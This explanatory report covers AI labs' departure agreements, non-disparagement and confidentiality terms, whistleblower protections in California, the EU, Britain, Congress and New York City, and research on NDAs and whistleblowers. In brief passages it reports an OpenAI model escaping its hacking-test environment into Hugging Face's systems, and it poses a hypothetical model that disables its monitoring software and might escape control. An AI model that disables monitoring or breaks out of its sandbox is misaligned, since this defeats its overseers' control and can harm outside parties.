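Altman's claim not to have known is harder to accept. He had signed the agreement that contained the cancellation rule, and Kwon had signed letters telling departing employees about it. But Altman's signature shows only that he had the chance to read the clause, which was on page 51. Chief executives sign many papers drafted by their lawyers, and the published pages of the agreement do not mention criticism. Those pages are good evidence that he approved the power to cancel units, but weaker evidence that he knew his staff were using it to obtain silence. OpenAI did not answer Vox's question about how the clauses got into the agreement without his knowledge.

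In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In a declaration filed with the brief, one of them, Todor Markov, said that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew about the exit practices and how involved he was in them, according to Fortune (2025). Markov was by then working at Anthropic, a competitor, and his declaration is one side of a dispute.

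On 23 May OpenAI wrote to its former employees. According to CNBC, which saw the message, the company said it had not cancelled vested units and would not do so. It also said it would not enforce the agreements they had signed not to disparage the company or recruit its staff. It removed the ban on criticism from its standard departure papers and apologised for waiting so long. Some former employees have since publicly confirmed their release.

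The release excluded mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee, so Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described it as covering a majority of past employees. Senior people with lawyers tend to negotiate mutual agreements, so the exception probably applied to some of the best-informed leavers, perhaps including Sutskever. In August 2024 Altman wrote that the company had voided the non-disparagement terms and the provisions allowing it to cancel vested equity.

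### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's rivals soon faced questions about their own exit papers. At the end of June 2024, Habryka wrote on LessWrong, relying on private information, that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. He added that he knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity.

Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish replied there within days. He said the company had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said this routine use conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had begun removing the terms in June. He added that anyone who had signed them was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against anyone raising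 safety concerns.

Anthropic's practice was therefore milder than OpenAI's in an important respect, because employees who turned down its terms lost only the severance on offer, while those leaving OpenAI stood to lose pay they had already earned. The effect on the public was similar when someone accepted, since a reporter talking to that person would not have known that Anthropic had paid for her discretion. McCandlish's assurance about enforcement covered safety concerns, which leaves some doubt about whether it protected a signer who wanted to criticise, for example, the company's politics or business conduct.

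Anthropic later formalised the commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the versions in force in 2025, it undertook not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly, and it let anyone who signed such a clause disclose that it existed. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is better evidence of how the company behaves now, because he accused it in public posts of gambling with people's lives as soon as he left. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Anthropic employees must stay six months before any equity vests, so he gave up his unvested shares by leaving after four. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which he criticised in the same posts. Under the 2024 release, OpenAI could have tried to take that equity back.

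Less is public about Google DeepMind's exit terms, and the best-known complaint is about its non-compete agreements. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that DeepMind had used them to bar some staff in Britain from working for a rival for up to a year after leaving, while still paying them. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher then at Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind staff regularly contacted him in despair about how to escape these terms, and he urged people not to sign them. Google said that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively. California refuses to enforce almost all such agreements, so most employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based in San Francisco, do not face them.

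A non-compete does not forbid criticism and could lead to more of it. In the four-choice example, the researcher leaves silently if she has an offer from a rival lab and speaks out if she doesn't. A DeepMind researcher who cannot join a competitor for a year might go to a university or a government institute instead. But she depends on DeepMind for her pay during that year, which gives her a reason to say nothing until it ends.

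### What OpenAI withdrew and what remains

| Term in OpenAI's 2024 papers | What changed | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Promise not to criticise | Removed from standard papers; most former staff released | Mutual agreements |
| Cancelling vested equity | OpenAI promised never to do it, and Altman later said the power was void | Little, if the company keeps its word |
| Confidentiality duty | Nothing | The whole duty, with no end date |
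| Control over share sales | A spokesperson expected equal treatment to continue | The company's choice of when and to whom people may sell |
| Unvested equity | New hires now earn equity sooner | Anyone who leaves still loses the unvested part |

Kokotajlo refused every new obligation when he left OpenAI, but the confidentiality terms he had signed on joining still bound him. The General Release expressly preserved those earlier terms, so its withdrawal did not affect them.

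People disagree about how much such terms constrain those who sign them. Habryka said he had met many people who seemed constrained by confidentiality agreements alone. They did not feel able to judge what the wording allowed, so they shared almost nothing about the organisation. Another participant in the same discussion had signed OpenAI confidentiality agreements about three times, once for a month's work and otherwise for an event and an office visit. He found them reasonable because they did not cover what he learned in other ways. Both could be right, since an event guest has only a few specific things to keep confidential, while someone who has worked at a lab for three years may struggle to tell which of her opinions rest on confidential facts.

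OpenAI kept its control over tender offers in May 2024. A spokesperson told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as others and that the company did not expect this to change. Piper asked for a firm commitment not to exclude people who refused to sign or who criticised OpenAI. The company reorganised its for-profit arm in October 2025, so the 2023 agreement may no longer govern employees' equity, but private companies usually keep some control over tender offers.

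Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, with about $700,000 in vested shares, a large part of his wealth. He could not sell them until the company had gone public and the subsequent lockup period had ended. Roytburg (2026) reported in *‘I’m just stuck’* that the morning after he left, Ho posted that the labs were overvalued and advised former colleagues to sell what they could. If people believed him, his own shares would lose value. Criticising OpenAI publicly within a day of leaving, with that much money at stake, would have been reckless under the 2024 release. But his criticism concerned finances, and he still needed the labs' goodwill because he was starting a company that would sell them training data.

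Ho's timing also reflects a change in how quickly employees earn equity. Under the 2023 agreement nothing vested in the first year, so he would have left with no shares. OpenAI ended its vesting restriction for new hires in December 2025, when it was competing hard for staff, according to Fortune (2025). This weakens one hold on employees, since new hires who leave in their first months no longer forfeit all their equity. It also means that more short-term employees leave owning part of the company, so fewer of them count as independent experts.

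### The labs' case for confidentiality

Nobody in these disputes proposed that a departing employee should be free to reveal everything. The labs have good reasons for secrecy, and the most ordinary is commercial. A lab may spend a great deal on methods that fail before it finds one that works, and someone who knows which one works can pass it on in a few sentences. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A lab that let former employees talk freely about its methods could therefore lose the right to sue a competitor that stole them.

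Security is a stronger reason if these systems are as dangerous as many lab employees think. Some of the best support for it comes from Kokotajlo, a critic of the labs, who told 80,000 Hours it was quite plausible that China could steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of a leading American model. He said security staff at the companies had told him they assumed Chinese intelligence was probably already inside. If so, a former employee who described a lab's defences, even to show that they were poor, might help an attacker.

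But Kokotajlo also said that the labs were not trying very hard to stop this espionage. They could limit which researchers may talk to each other and who has access to the weights, but they mostly choose not to because it would slow them down. Confidentiality agreements deter ordinary leaks to rivals, but they do nothing to stop a spy. A lab that is strict with its former staff and relaxed about access to its weights is protecting itself more carefully against embarrassment than against theft.

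Some information is dangerous no matter who has it. Testers checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may have to collect the instructions they fear it would give. A method for defeating a model's safeguards is useful to criminals until the lab fixes the weakness. Many safety researchers would also like discoveries that make AI more capable to stay secret, because publishing them helps every lab go faster. The labs and their most worried critics therefore partly share an interest in secrecy.

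These arguments justify keeping particular facts secret, but a ban on disparagement also covers opinions and facts that are already public. A lab could defend the ban by arguing that the public tends to believe a former employee who accuses it of recklessness, and that it may be unable to reply without revealing confidential information. That is a real difficulty, but every employer with secrets has it, and OpenAI and Anthropic both concluded in 2024 that they could manage without the standard clause.

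Even where secrecy has a good purpose, the company usually decides first what counts as secret. In 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, for leaking. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, summarises his account that the material he had shared contained nothing non-public, and that the company was really reacting to a memo he had given the board about its poor security. More than a week after he told his story, OpenAI had not responded, though it may have had good grounds that it could not discuss. A former employee who is unsure whether a fact is confidential can ask permission before speaking, which under the 2024 release meant getting written consent from OpenAI's chief operating officer.

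## What the law protects

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released most of its former staff from their promises not to criticise it, thirteen current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They wrote that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. They added that employees could share this information, but their confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies themselves.

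The signers argued that whistleblower law did not help much because it concentrates on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. In 2024, a researcher who thought her lab was about to release a dangerous model usually could not name a law it was breaking, whereas an employee who sees a factory dumping toxic waste in a river usually can.

The signers asked the labs to commit to four things:

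- to make no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity;
- to give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation;
- to support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

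"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a 2024 open letter, accepts that employees should try an anonymous channel before going public, once an adequate one exists. Until then, it says, they should remain free to tell the public.

Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four current ones signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current lab employee to give his name. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

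### Older limits on silence agreements

American law already restricted what a company could make its employees promise. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares and other investments, forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible breach of securities law to SEC staff, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the SEC can act even if the agreement silenced nobody. In the SEC's first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a confidentiality form it had used in internal investigations, although the SEC knew of no employee whom the form had stopped from reporting.

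In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate the company under this rule. They alleged that its agreements required employees to give up rewards for reporting and to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The General Release that Vox published had an exception for government agencies, so the allegation about consent presumably concerned other documents. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports.

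The rule would not have helped most of the people who signed the Right to Warn letter. A lab can break securities law by misleading investors about its safety, but not simply by building something dangerous.

California goes a little further. Its 2021 Silenced No More Act generally bars employers from using employment or severance agreements to stop people discussing unlawful acts in the workplace. Employers must also give departing employees at least five business days to consider a severance agreement, which is about the same as the seven days OpenAI allowed. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects employees who report suspected violations of law to a government agency or a manager. Neither law prevents a company from paying for silence about conduct that is alarming but legal. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and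 Koch, 2026), most other states also protect only reports of illegality, though New York is an exception.

### California's SB 53

In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models that added a chapter on whistleblowers to the Labor Code. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or have begun to, a threshold meant to spare smaller developers. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, has these main terms:

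- **Who may report.** The chapter covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone.
- **What they may report.** An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that her information shows one of two things. Either the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk", or the company has broken SB 53's own safety rules. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a largely unsupervised model, or a model evading control.
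- **Whom they may tell.** They may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem.
- **What happens if the company retaliates.** The employee can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. A court can stop the retaliation while the case continues, and it must weigh the chilling effect on her colleagues when it decides whether to do so. If she wins, it can award her legal fees.

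Labs with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who makes a report, and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

The law sets a high threshold for the danger an employee must fear to be protected. In July 2026, an OpenAI model being tested for its hacking ability broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues thought it unclear whether the law would have protected a hypothetical employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. Under SB 53, she would have needed to fear a far worse break-in than the one that occurred.

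The other ground for reporting, a breach of SB 53's own rules, may prove more useful because the employee does not have to show that 50 people might die. The rules require a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. SB 53 also preserves section 1102.5, so employees outside the covered group can report such breaches. Some conduct that was worrying but legal in 2024 is now illegal, and so reportable. But a lab decides much of what goes into its framework and can make it vague enough to be hard to violate.

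Critics thought the legislature had given up too much. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The enacted definition of a covered employee is narrow. An engineer who works on training speed and comes across a serious danger is covered only if her job includes handling such risks. The definition also doesn't mention contractors, former employees or outside testers. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, nevertheless credited the law with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell employees about their rights.

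Little of what covered employees report will reach the public. SB 53 exempts their reports from California's public records law. The attorney general may share the reports with the legislature, the governor or federal agencies. From January 2027, the attorney general must also publish an annual summary, but it may include only anonymous, combined information. An employee could therefore report a serious danger, and the state could act on it, without the public learning which lab was involved.

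### The European Union and Britain

A 2019 European Union directive forbids retaliation against people, including contractors and former workers, who report breaches of many kinds of EU law. From August 2026, the directive also covers breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The AI Office, which oversees the developers of the largest models, opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025.

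A report must still concern a breach, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so failing to do so is a breach. The directive also protects a worker who goes public, including through the press, if she reported to the authorities and they took no appropriate action in time, usually within three months. She can go public at once if she has reasonable grounds to think the breach is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that the authorities would not deal with it properly. This comes close to what the Right to Warn signers wanted, but it probably does little for most employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but she would have trouble using a European employment law to challenge her dismissal in California.

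Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, outside the EU. Since 1998, British law has protected workers who disclose a danger to health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law, and it voids contract terms that would prevent a protected disclosure. It can also protect disclosures to the press, but under much stricter conditions than disclosures to an employer or regulator.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

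Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors throughout the AI industry who report a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI, a violation of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief that the problem exists, and a danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths to qualify.

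The bill covers reports to regulators, the attorney general, law enforcement agencies, members and committees of Congress, and managers or colleagues with authority to act. A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to a federal court if the department made no final decision within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and damages. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first, as OpenAI's 2024 release would have done.

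Gitau and colleagues, who work on AI whistleblowing at two non-profit groups, want Congress to pass the bill but found several weaknesses in it. The phrase about failing to respond appropriately could require a whistleblower to prove both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly. The company could then defend itself by pointing to any response it had made. The bill also does not cover many people who test models for outside organisations, because they work neither for the lab nor directly under contract to it.

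The law's treatment of equity is also uncertain, since courts have disagreed about whether unvested equity counts as pay. Gitau and colleagues put median pay for an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, based on self-reported figures, with roughly half in equity. If a court counted only cash, doubling a year's lost salary would give a dismissed engineer about $557,000, the same as she would have earned that year by keeping quiet. The people with the most to lose are often senior employees, who know the most.

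The bill would stop a lab from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who makes a protected report, but a broadly worded agreement may still deter employees who don't know this. Gitau and colleagues would add a ban, like the SEC's, on discouraging reports.

The bill went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and the legislation tracker BillTrack50 showed no further action a year later. Twenty-two groups had written to the committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Grassley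 tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent in late September. This procedure skips committee and debate but fails if any senator objects. The bill was still pending in early November.

Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses, and its supporters must start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still arguing on 1 December over what to attach to the defence bill, with much of the attention on chip export controls. The whistleblower bill could well return, because Democrats will control both chambers from January and four of its seven sponsors are Democrats.

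Congress could also remove some existing protection. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the safety of the most capable models, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. One of the bill's two authors was reworking it in November to override only weaker state laws. If Congress displaced SB 53's safety rules, employees could no longer report breaches of them, and their protection would depend on what the federal law put in place of those rules.

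### Paying whistleblowers in New York City

Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill pays people for reporting. Julie Menin, speaker of the New York City Council, has proposed giving whistleblowers a share of the fines the city collects from AI companies, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat* reports that whoever filed the complaint would receive 25 per cent. Under a separate bill, the city's whistleblower law would also cover employees, and some contractors, who report conduct involving AI if they have good reason to think it creates a serious and specific danger to the public. The council discussed the package at a hearing on 5 October 2026 but did not pass it that month.

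The idea has a precedent in the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases. Its appeal to a lab employee would depend on the size of the fines, and another bill in the package sets a maximum of $25,000 per violation. A reward of a quarter of that would be $6,250, so someone with as much equity at risk as Kokotajlo, about $1.7 million, would need the city to collect 272 maximum fines to break even. The reward could still matter to an employee who has little equity or has already been dismissed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected that combining bounties with lawsuits and penalties would create substantial litigation risk (Tomkowitz, 2026, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*).

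### One warning, five listeners

Suppose a safety researcher at a large lab in San Francisco sees a model switch off its monitoring software during a test. Her managers cut the follow-up testing from four weeks to four days and plan to release the model on schedule. She reasonably believes the model could escape the company's control and cause many deaths. The lab's published framework does not specify how long tests must last, so she cannot point to any law the lab has broken. Whether the law protected her would depend on whom she told.

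| She tells | California law now | Federal bill, if enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected | Protected |
| California's attorney general | Protected | Probably protected, although the bill does not name state officials |
| A member of Congress | Unclear, since SB 53 covers "a federal authority" without defining it | Protected |
| A journalist | Not protected | Not protected |
| An outside researcher | Not protected | Not protected |

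If the framework had promised four weeks of testing, cutting it to four days would itself have been a breach, and any colleague who knew of it could have told the attorney general. If the researcher worked on advertising instead of safety, and the framework promised nothing, California law would not protect her report of the danger. In the federal column, the lab could argue that four days of testing was an appropriate response.

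Asking an outside researcher for a second opinion is riskier for an insider than it might seem, because she would have to describe the test. Gitau's co-author Karl Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit whose Third Opinion service lets insiders consult independent experts anonymously, but only about questions that reveal nothing confidential.

If she told a journalist, the lab could dismiss her and might sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. A similar dispute arose under Sarbanes-Oxley, the federal law that protects employees of public companies who report shareholder fraud. Boeing dismissed two auditors who had told a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in its financial controls. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California held that the law protected reports to the authorities and to managers, but not to the press. If OpenAI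 and Anthropic sell shares to the public, their employees will gain this protection, with the same limit.

Gitau and colleagues propose that Congress protect public disclosure where official channels have failed or would be futile, or where the danger is imminent and serious. They call this unprecedented in the United States, but Congress already gives federal government employees something similar. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government was cutting protection on overnight flights to save money. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the whistleblower law for federal employees could cover him, because no statute specifically prohibited the disclosure. Extending such protection to lab employees has a drawback, since an employee might publish details that help a competitor or an attacker, and might be wrong about the danger. A judge could decide afterwards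 whether she had reasonable grounds, but the information would already be public.

If she gave the newspaper only general criticism, such as her view that the company is reckless, she would not breach her duty of confidentiality, but the whistleblower laws would not protect her, because she would have reported nothing to an official or a manager. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so it does not protect her from a private employer. California forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, which may help someone who campaigns for an AI law. Otherwise her job depends on how much public criticism the company will tolerate. The promises OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2024 about non-disparagement agreements concerned what people had signed, and did not guarantee that an employee could criticise the company and keep her job.

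## Studies of silence agreements and whistleblowing in other workplaces

In 2019 and 2020, California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) to conceal unlawful conduct at work, which gave economists a chance to measure what workers said afterwards. An NDA is a contract that requires confidentiality, and it often includes a promise not to disparage the employer. The states were responding to the #MeToo movement, which had drawn attention to companies that used NDAs to hide sexual harassment. Employers could still use NDAs to protect trade secrets. California's law was the broadest. It explicitly covered non-disparagement agreements and applied to contracts that workers had already signed, while New Jersey's covered only discrimination, harassment and retaliation.

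### Employer reviews after the law changed

*Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) examined about 3.65 million reviews from January 2015 to June 2021 on Glassdoor, where current and former employees rate an employer from one to five stars. The three states also passed other measures against harassment at about the same time, such as training rules and limits on forced arbitration. Those measures may have improved workplaces and so raised ratings, which means that simply comparing the three states with the rest would have been misleading.

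The researchers therefore compared industries. In a survey of 33,000 workers, 41 per cent of those in construction had an NDA, compared with 70 per cent in professional, scientific and technical services. If NDAs suppress criticism, the new laws should have lowered ratings most in the industries that use NDAs most. The researchers measured the difference in rating changes between high-NDA and low-NDA industries in the three states. They then subtracted the same difference in states that had not changed their laws, to account for national trends within each industry.

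In an industry with average NDA use, ratings fell by about 0.16 stars, or nearly 5 per cent. Out of every 1,000 reviews, about 47 fewer gave five stars and about 23 more gave one star. Reviewers wrote 8 per cent more about the drawbacks of the job and no more about its good points. They mentioned harassment or bullying 22 per cent more often and became 20 per cent less likely to hide details such as their job title. The journal version, published in 2026, has similar figures. According to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), the average rating fell by about 6 per cent, and the drop was concentrated among firms that already had low ratings.

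The 5 per cent figure is an extrapolation that compares an industry where 60 per cent of workers have NDAs with one where nobody does, and the data include no industry without NDAs. The estimated difference between construction and professional services, the two extremes, is about 0.08 stars. The change in contracts may not explain the whole effect, because the laws also banned retaliation against workers who spoke out. The researchers attributed 20 to 30 per cent of the effect to news coverage of NDAs. The effect is unlikely to reflect worsening workplaces, since an early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that safety and other working conditions improved after states limited NDAs.

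An effect on the press would matter more for the labs, since their critics often speak through reporters. In *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025) found that news coverage of companies rose relative to a control group after state laws weakened NDAs about misconduct, and that it became significantly more negative. Most of the extra articles concerned legal issues and corporate social responsibility. The increase was concentrated among firms with large workforces and high media visibility, and frontier labs are certainly visible in the media.

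It is hard to know how far these results carry over to a lab. Sockin and colleagues expected NDAs to have less effect on Glassdoor than elsewhere because its reviews are anonymous, although companies have sued the site more than 100 times to learn who wrote a review. Their reasoning suggests that an agreement would have a larger effect on a lab critic who speaks under her own name. But even without the agreement, she would still risk her job, her friendships and perhaps shares worth millions, and few of the workers in the study had anything similar at stake. Lifting an agreement might therefore change less at a lab.

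Ratings fell in every category the researchers examined, including pay and career opportunities, which suggests that workers also became more willing to make criticisms that the laws did not protect. A whistleblower law for lab employees might have the same side effect. Yet California's law, which covered only unlawful acts, did not stop OpenAI from getting departing employees to promise not to criticize it.

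The closest equivalent at a lab was OpenAI's release of most of its former staff from non-disparagement terms in May 2024. A researcher could compare their public statements before and after the release with those of former employees of other labs. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, and it would be hard to interpret because Anthropic began dropping its own non-disparagement terms the following month and the controversy gave former employees of all the labs a reason to talk.

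### Terms that no court would enforce

A company's promise not to enforce an agreement frees people only if they hear of it and believe it. Research on non-compete agreements shows that workers often obey terms with no legal force.

In 2014 Starr, who co-wrote the Glassdoor study, worked with Prescott and Bishara to survey 11,505 people in the American labour force. Their paper *Noncompete Agreements in the U.S. Labor Force* (2020) reports that about 18 per cent had a non-compete, and that such terms were common even in states whose courts refuse to enforce them. In *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), they found that people with non-competes changed jobs less often, and tended to avoid competitors when they did, whether or not their state enforced the terms. An early version of that paper, *Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (2018), reports that non-competes played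 a part in employees' turning down about 40 per cent of the offers they received from competitors.

Employees' beliefs predicted their decisions better than the law did. Those who expected their employer to sue and win were nearly 60 percentage points more likely to turn down an offer because of the non-compete. Much of that difference disappeared once Starr and colleagues controlled for whether the employer had reminded the employee of the agreement. Employees who had been reminded were 39 points more likely to turn down an offer because of it. This is only a correlation, and employers may send reminders mainly to people they expect to lose.

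Correcting the mistaken belief only partly helps. In *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, Prescott and Starr (2024) told employees whether their non-competes were enforceable. The information changed what employees believed and planned to do, but they still took an unenforceable non-compete into account when considering a new job. Employers also have a reason to maintain the mistaken belief. According to a finding from the paper quoted in a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, employees with offers from competitors were about 40 percentage points more likely to receive a reminder of their non-compete if it was unenforceable.

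*Clause and Effect* (Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, 2026) reports a field experiment that assigned non-compete clauses at random, so it can test what the clauses cause and not only what they correlate with. The researchers worked with a finance firm that made about 14,000 offers of short-term work to freelance recruiters. Some contracts had no non-compete, some displayed one prominently, and others had it on page seven, where half of those who opened the contract spent 2.6 seconds or less. A competing firm then offered the recruiters work.

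The clause had no detectable effect until the first firm sent a closing message that reminded workers of their obligations. After the message, workers with a prominent clause were 36 per cent less likely to move to the competitor than workers without one, and those with a hidden clause were 52 per cent less likely. Neither firm enforced the terms, and the clause reduced moves even in states where it had no legal force. At the end, the first firm released some workers early, and they were 20 per cent more likely to apply for a competitor's job than those it had not yet released.

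OpenAI's departure letter resembled that closing message but added a deadline and a threat to equity. If lab employees behave like the recruiters, a promise of silence in a contract may have little influence until someone mentions it at the exit interview, when it may have a great deal. The early releases are more encouraging, since they suggest that telling people individually that they are free to speak, as OpenAI later did, changes what they do.

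Lab employees can afford lawyers, but the 2014 survey gives little reason to think that education protects people from the influence of non-competes. Among people who had ever signed one, about 41 per cent of those with a postgraduate education said it had influenced at least one job decision, compared with about 30 per cent of all signers.

Changing jobs is also different from speaking out. Cowgill and colleagues tested whether workers would pass the first firm's confidential information to its competitor, and found that removing the non-compete made no difference. But every contract in the experiment included an NDA, so it can't show what people would have disclosed without one. No lab has randomly assigned which departing employees sign a silence agreement, an experiment that would settle the question.

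### Thirty whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines people who exposed serious wrongdoing, whereas most people in the other studies had nothing dramatic to report. Its purpose was to advise governments on how to set up an office for AI whistleblowers. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. The researchers spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews and news reports and recording 58 facts about the person, the organisation and the outcome.

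| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation responsible | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive, at least in part | At least 87% |
| Bore a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost a job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |

The ranges allow for cases where the facts were unclear. About 80 per cent of the insiders were executives or mid-level employees. The two people who were certainly outsiders were Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, and Erin Brockovich, who exposed pollution by a Californian energy company. These findings support the view that outsiders rarely learn of hidden wrongdoing unless an insider tells them, although these two cases show that they sometimes do.

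The high figure for moral motives may be inflated, because whistleblowers have a reason to describe themselves as principled. Beri and Baker tried to allow for this by using several accounts of each case and considering what each person stood to gain. They also cited an earlier study of people who had reported pharmaceutical companies under a law that paid successful claimants 15 to 25 per cent of the money recovered. In that study, the leading motives were still integrity, justice and altruism.

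A more serious weakness, which Beri and Baker acknowledged, is that the sample includes only people who spoke out and became well known. The study therefore cannot show how many people saw similar wrongdoing and kept quiet, or what would have persuaded them to speak. Selecting for fame probably distorts the outcomes too. A person whose manager thanks her and fixes the problem is unlikely to appear on a list of notable whistleblowers, so the true rate of retaliation may well be lower than 57 per cent.

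Beri and Baker suspected that well-known cases also understate how many whistleblowers want anonymity, and evidence from the AI industry supports this. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) followed six named whistleblowers whose cases unfolded over years. It then found sixteen more cases, mostly from the year to February 2026, in which insiders had raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. AIWI reported that three of the six named whistleblowers had founded organisations that work on AI accountability, one still worked for the company involved, and one had won legal vindication but could not find a job.

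The older cases differ from those at the labs in other ways. At least 77 per cent of the 30 whistleblowers first reported while they still had their jobs, whereas Kokotajlo and Coxon made their public criticisms after resigning. The most common kinds of wrongdoing were fraud and safety violations, which employees can usually recognise. Only two of the 30 seem to have hesitated because they feared harming their organisation. That fear could be much more common among lab staff who are loyal to a mission, but again the sample includes only people who went on to report.

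If the pattern held at a frontier lab, about half of those who exposed something serious under their own names would damage their careers. Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83 per cent made their final report outside it. A lab could therefore expect to hear many complaints before the public does, provided that employees know where to report them and think it worthwhile.

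### Whether lab employees trust their reporting channels

In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign for AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. It wrote in *Call on AI Companies* (2025) that many of the current and former lab insiders it had interviewed did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected subtle, indirect consequences for using the official channels, more than outright dismissal. AIWI had an "okay" impression of the system at one or more of the labs.

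AIWI did not say how many people it interviewed or how it found them. It campaigns for stronger protection and advises worried insiders, so those who talk to it are probably more worried than their colleagues. Its interviews are good evidence that some employees distrust the channels, but they don't show whether that is a tenth of the staff or most of it.

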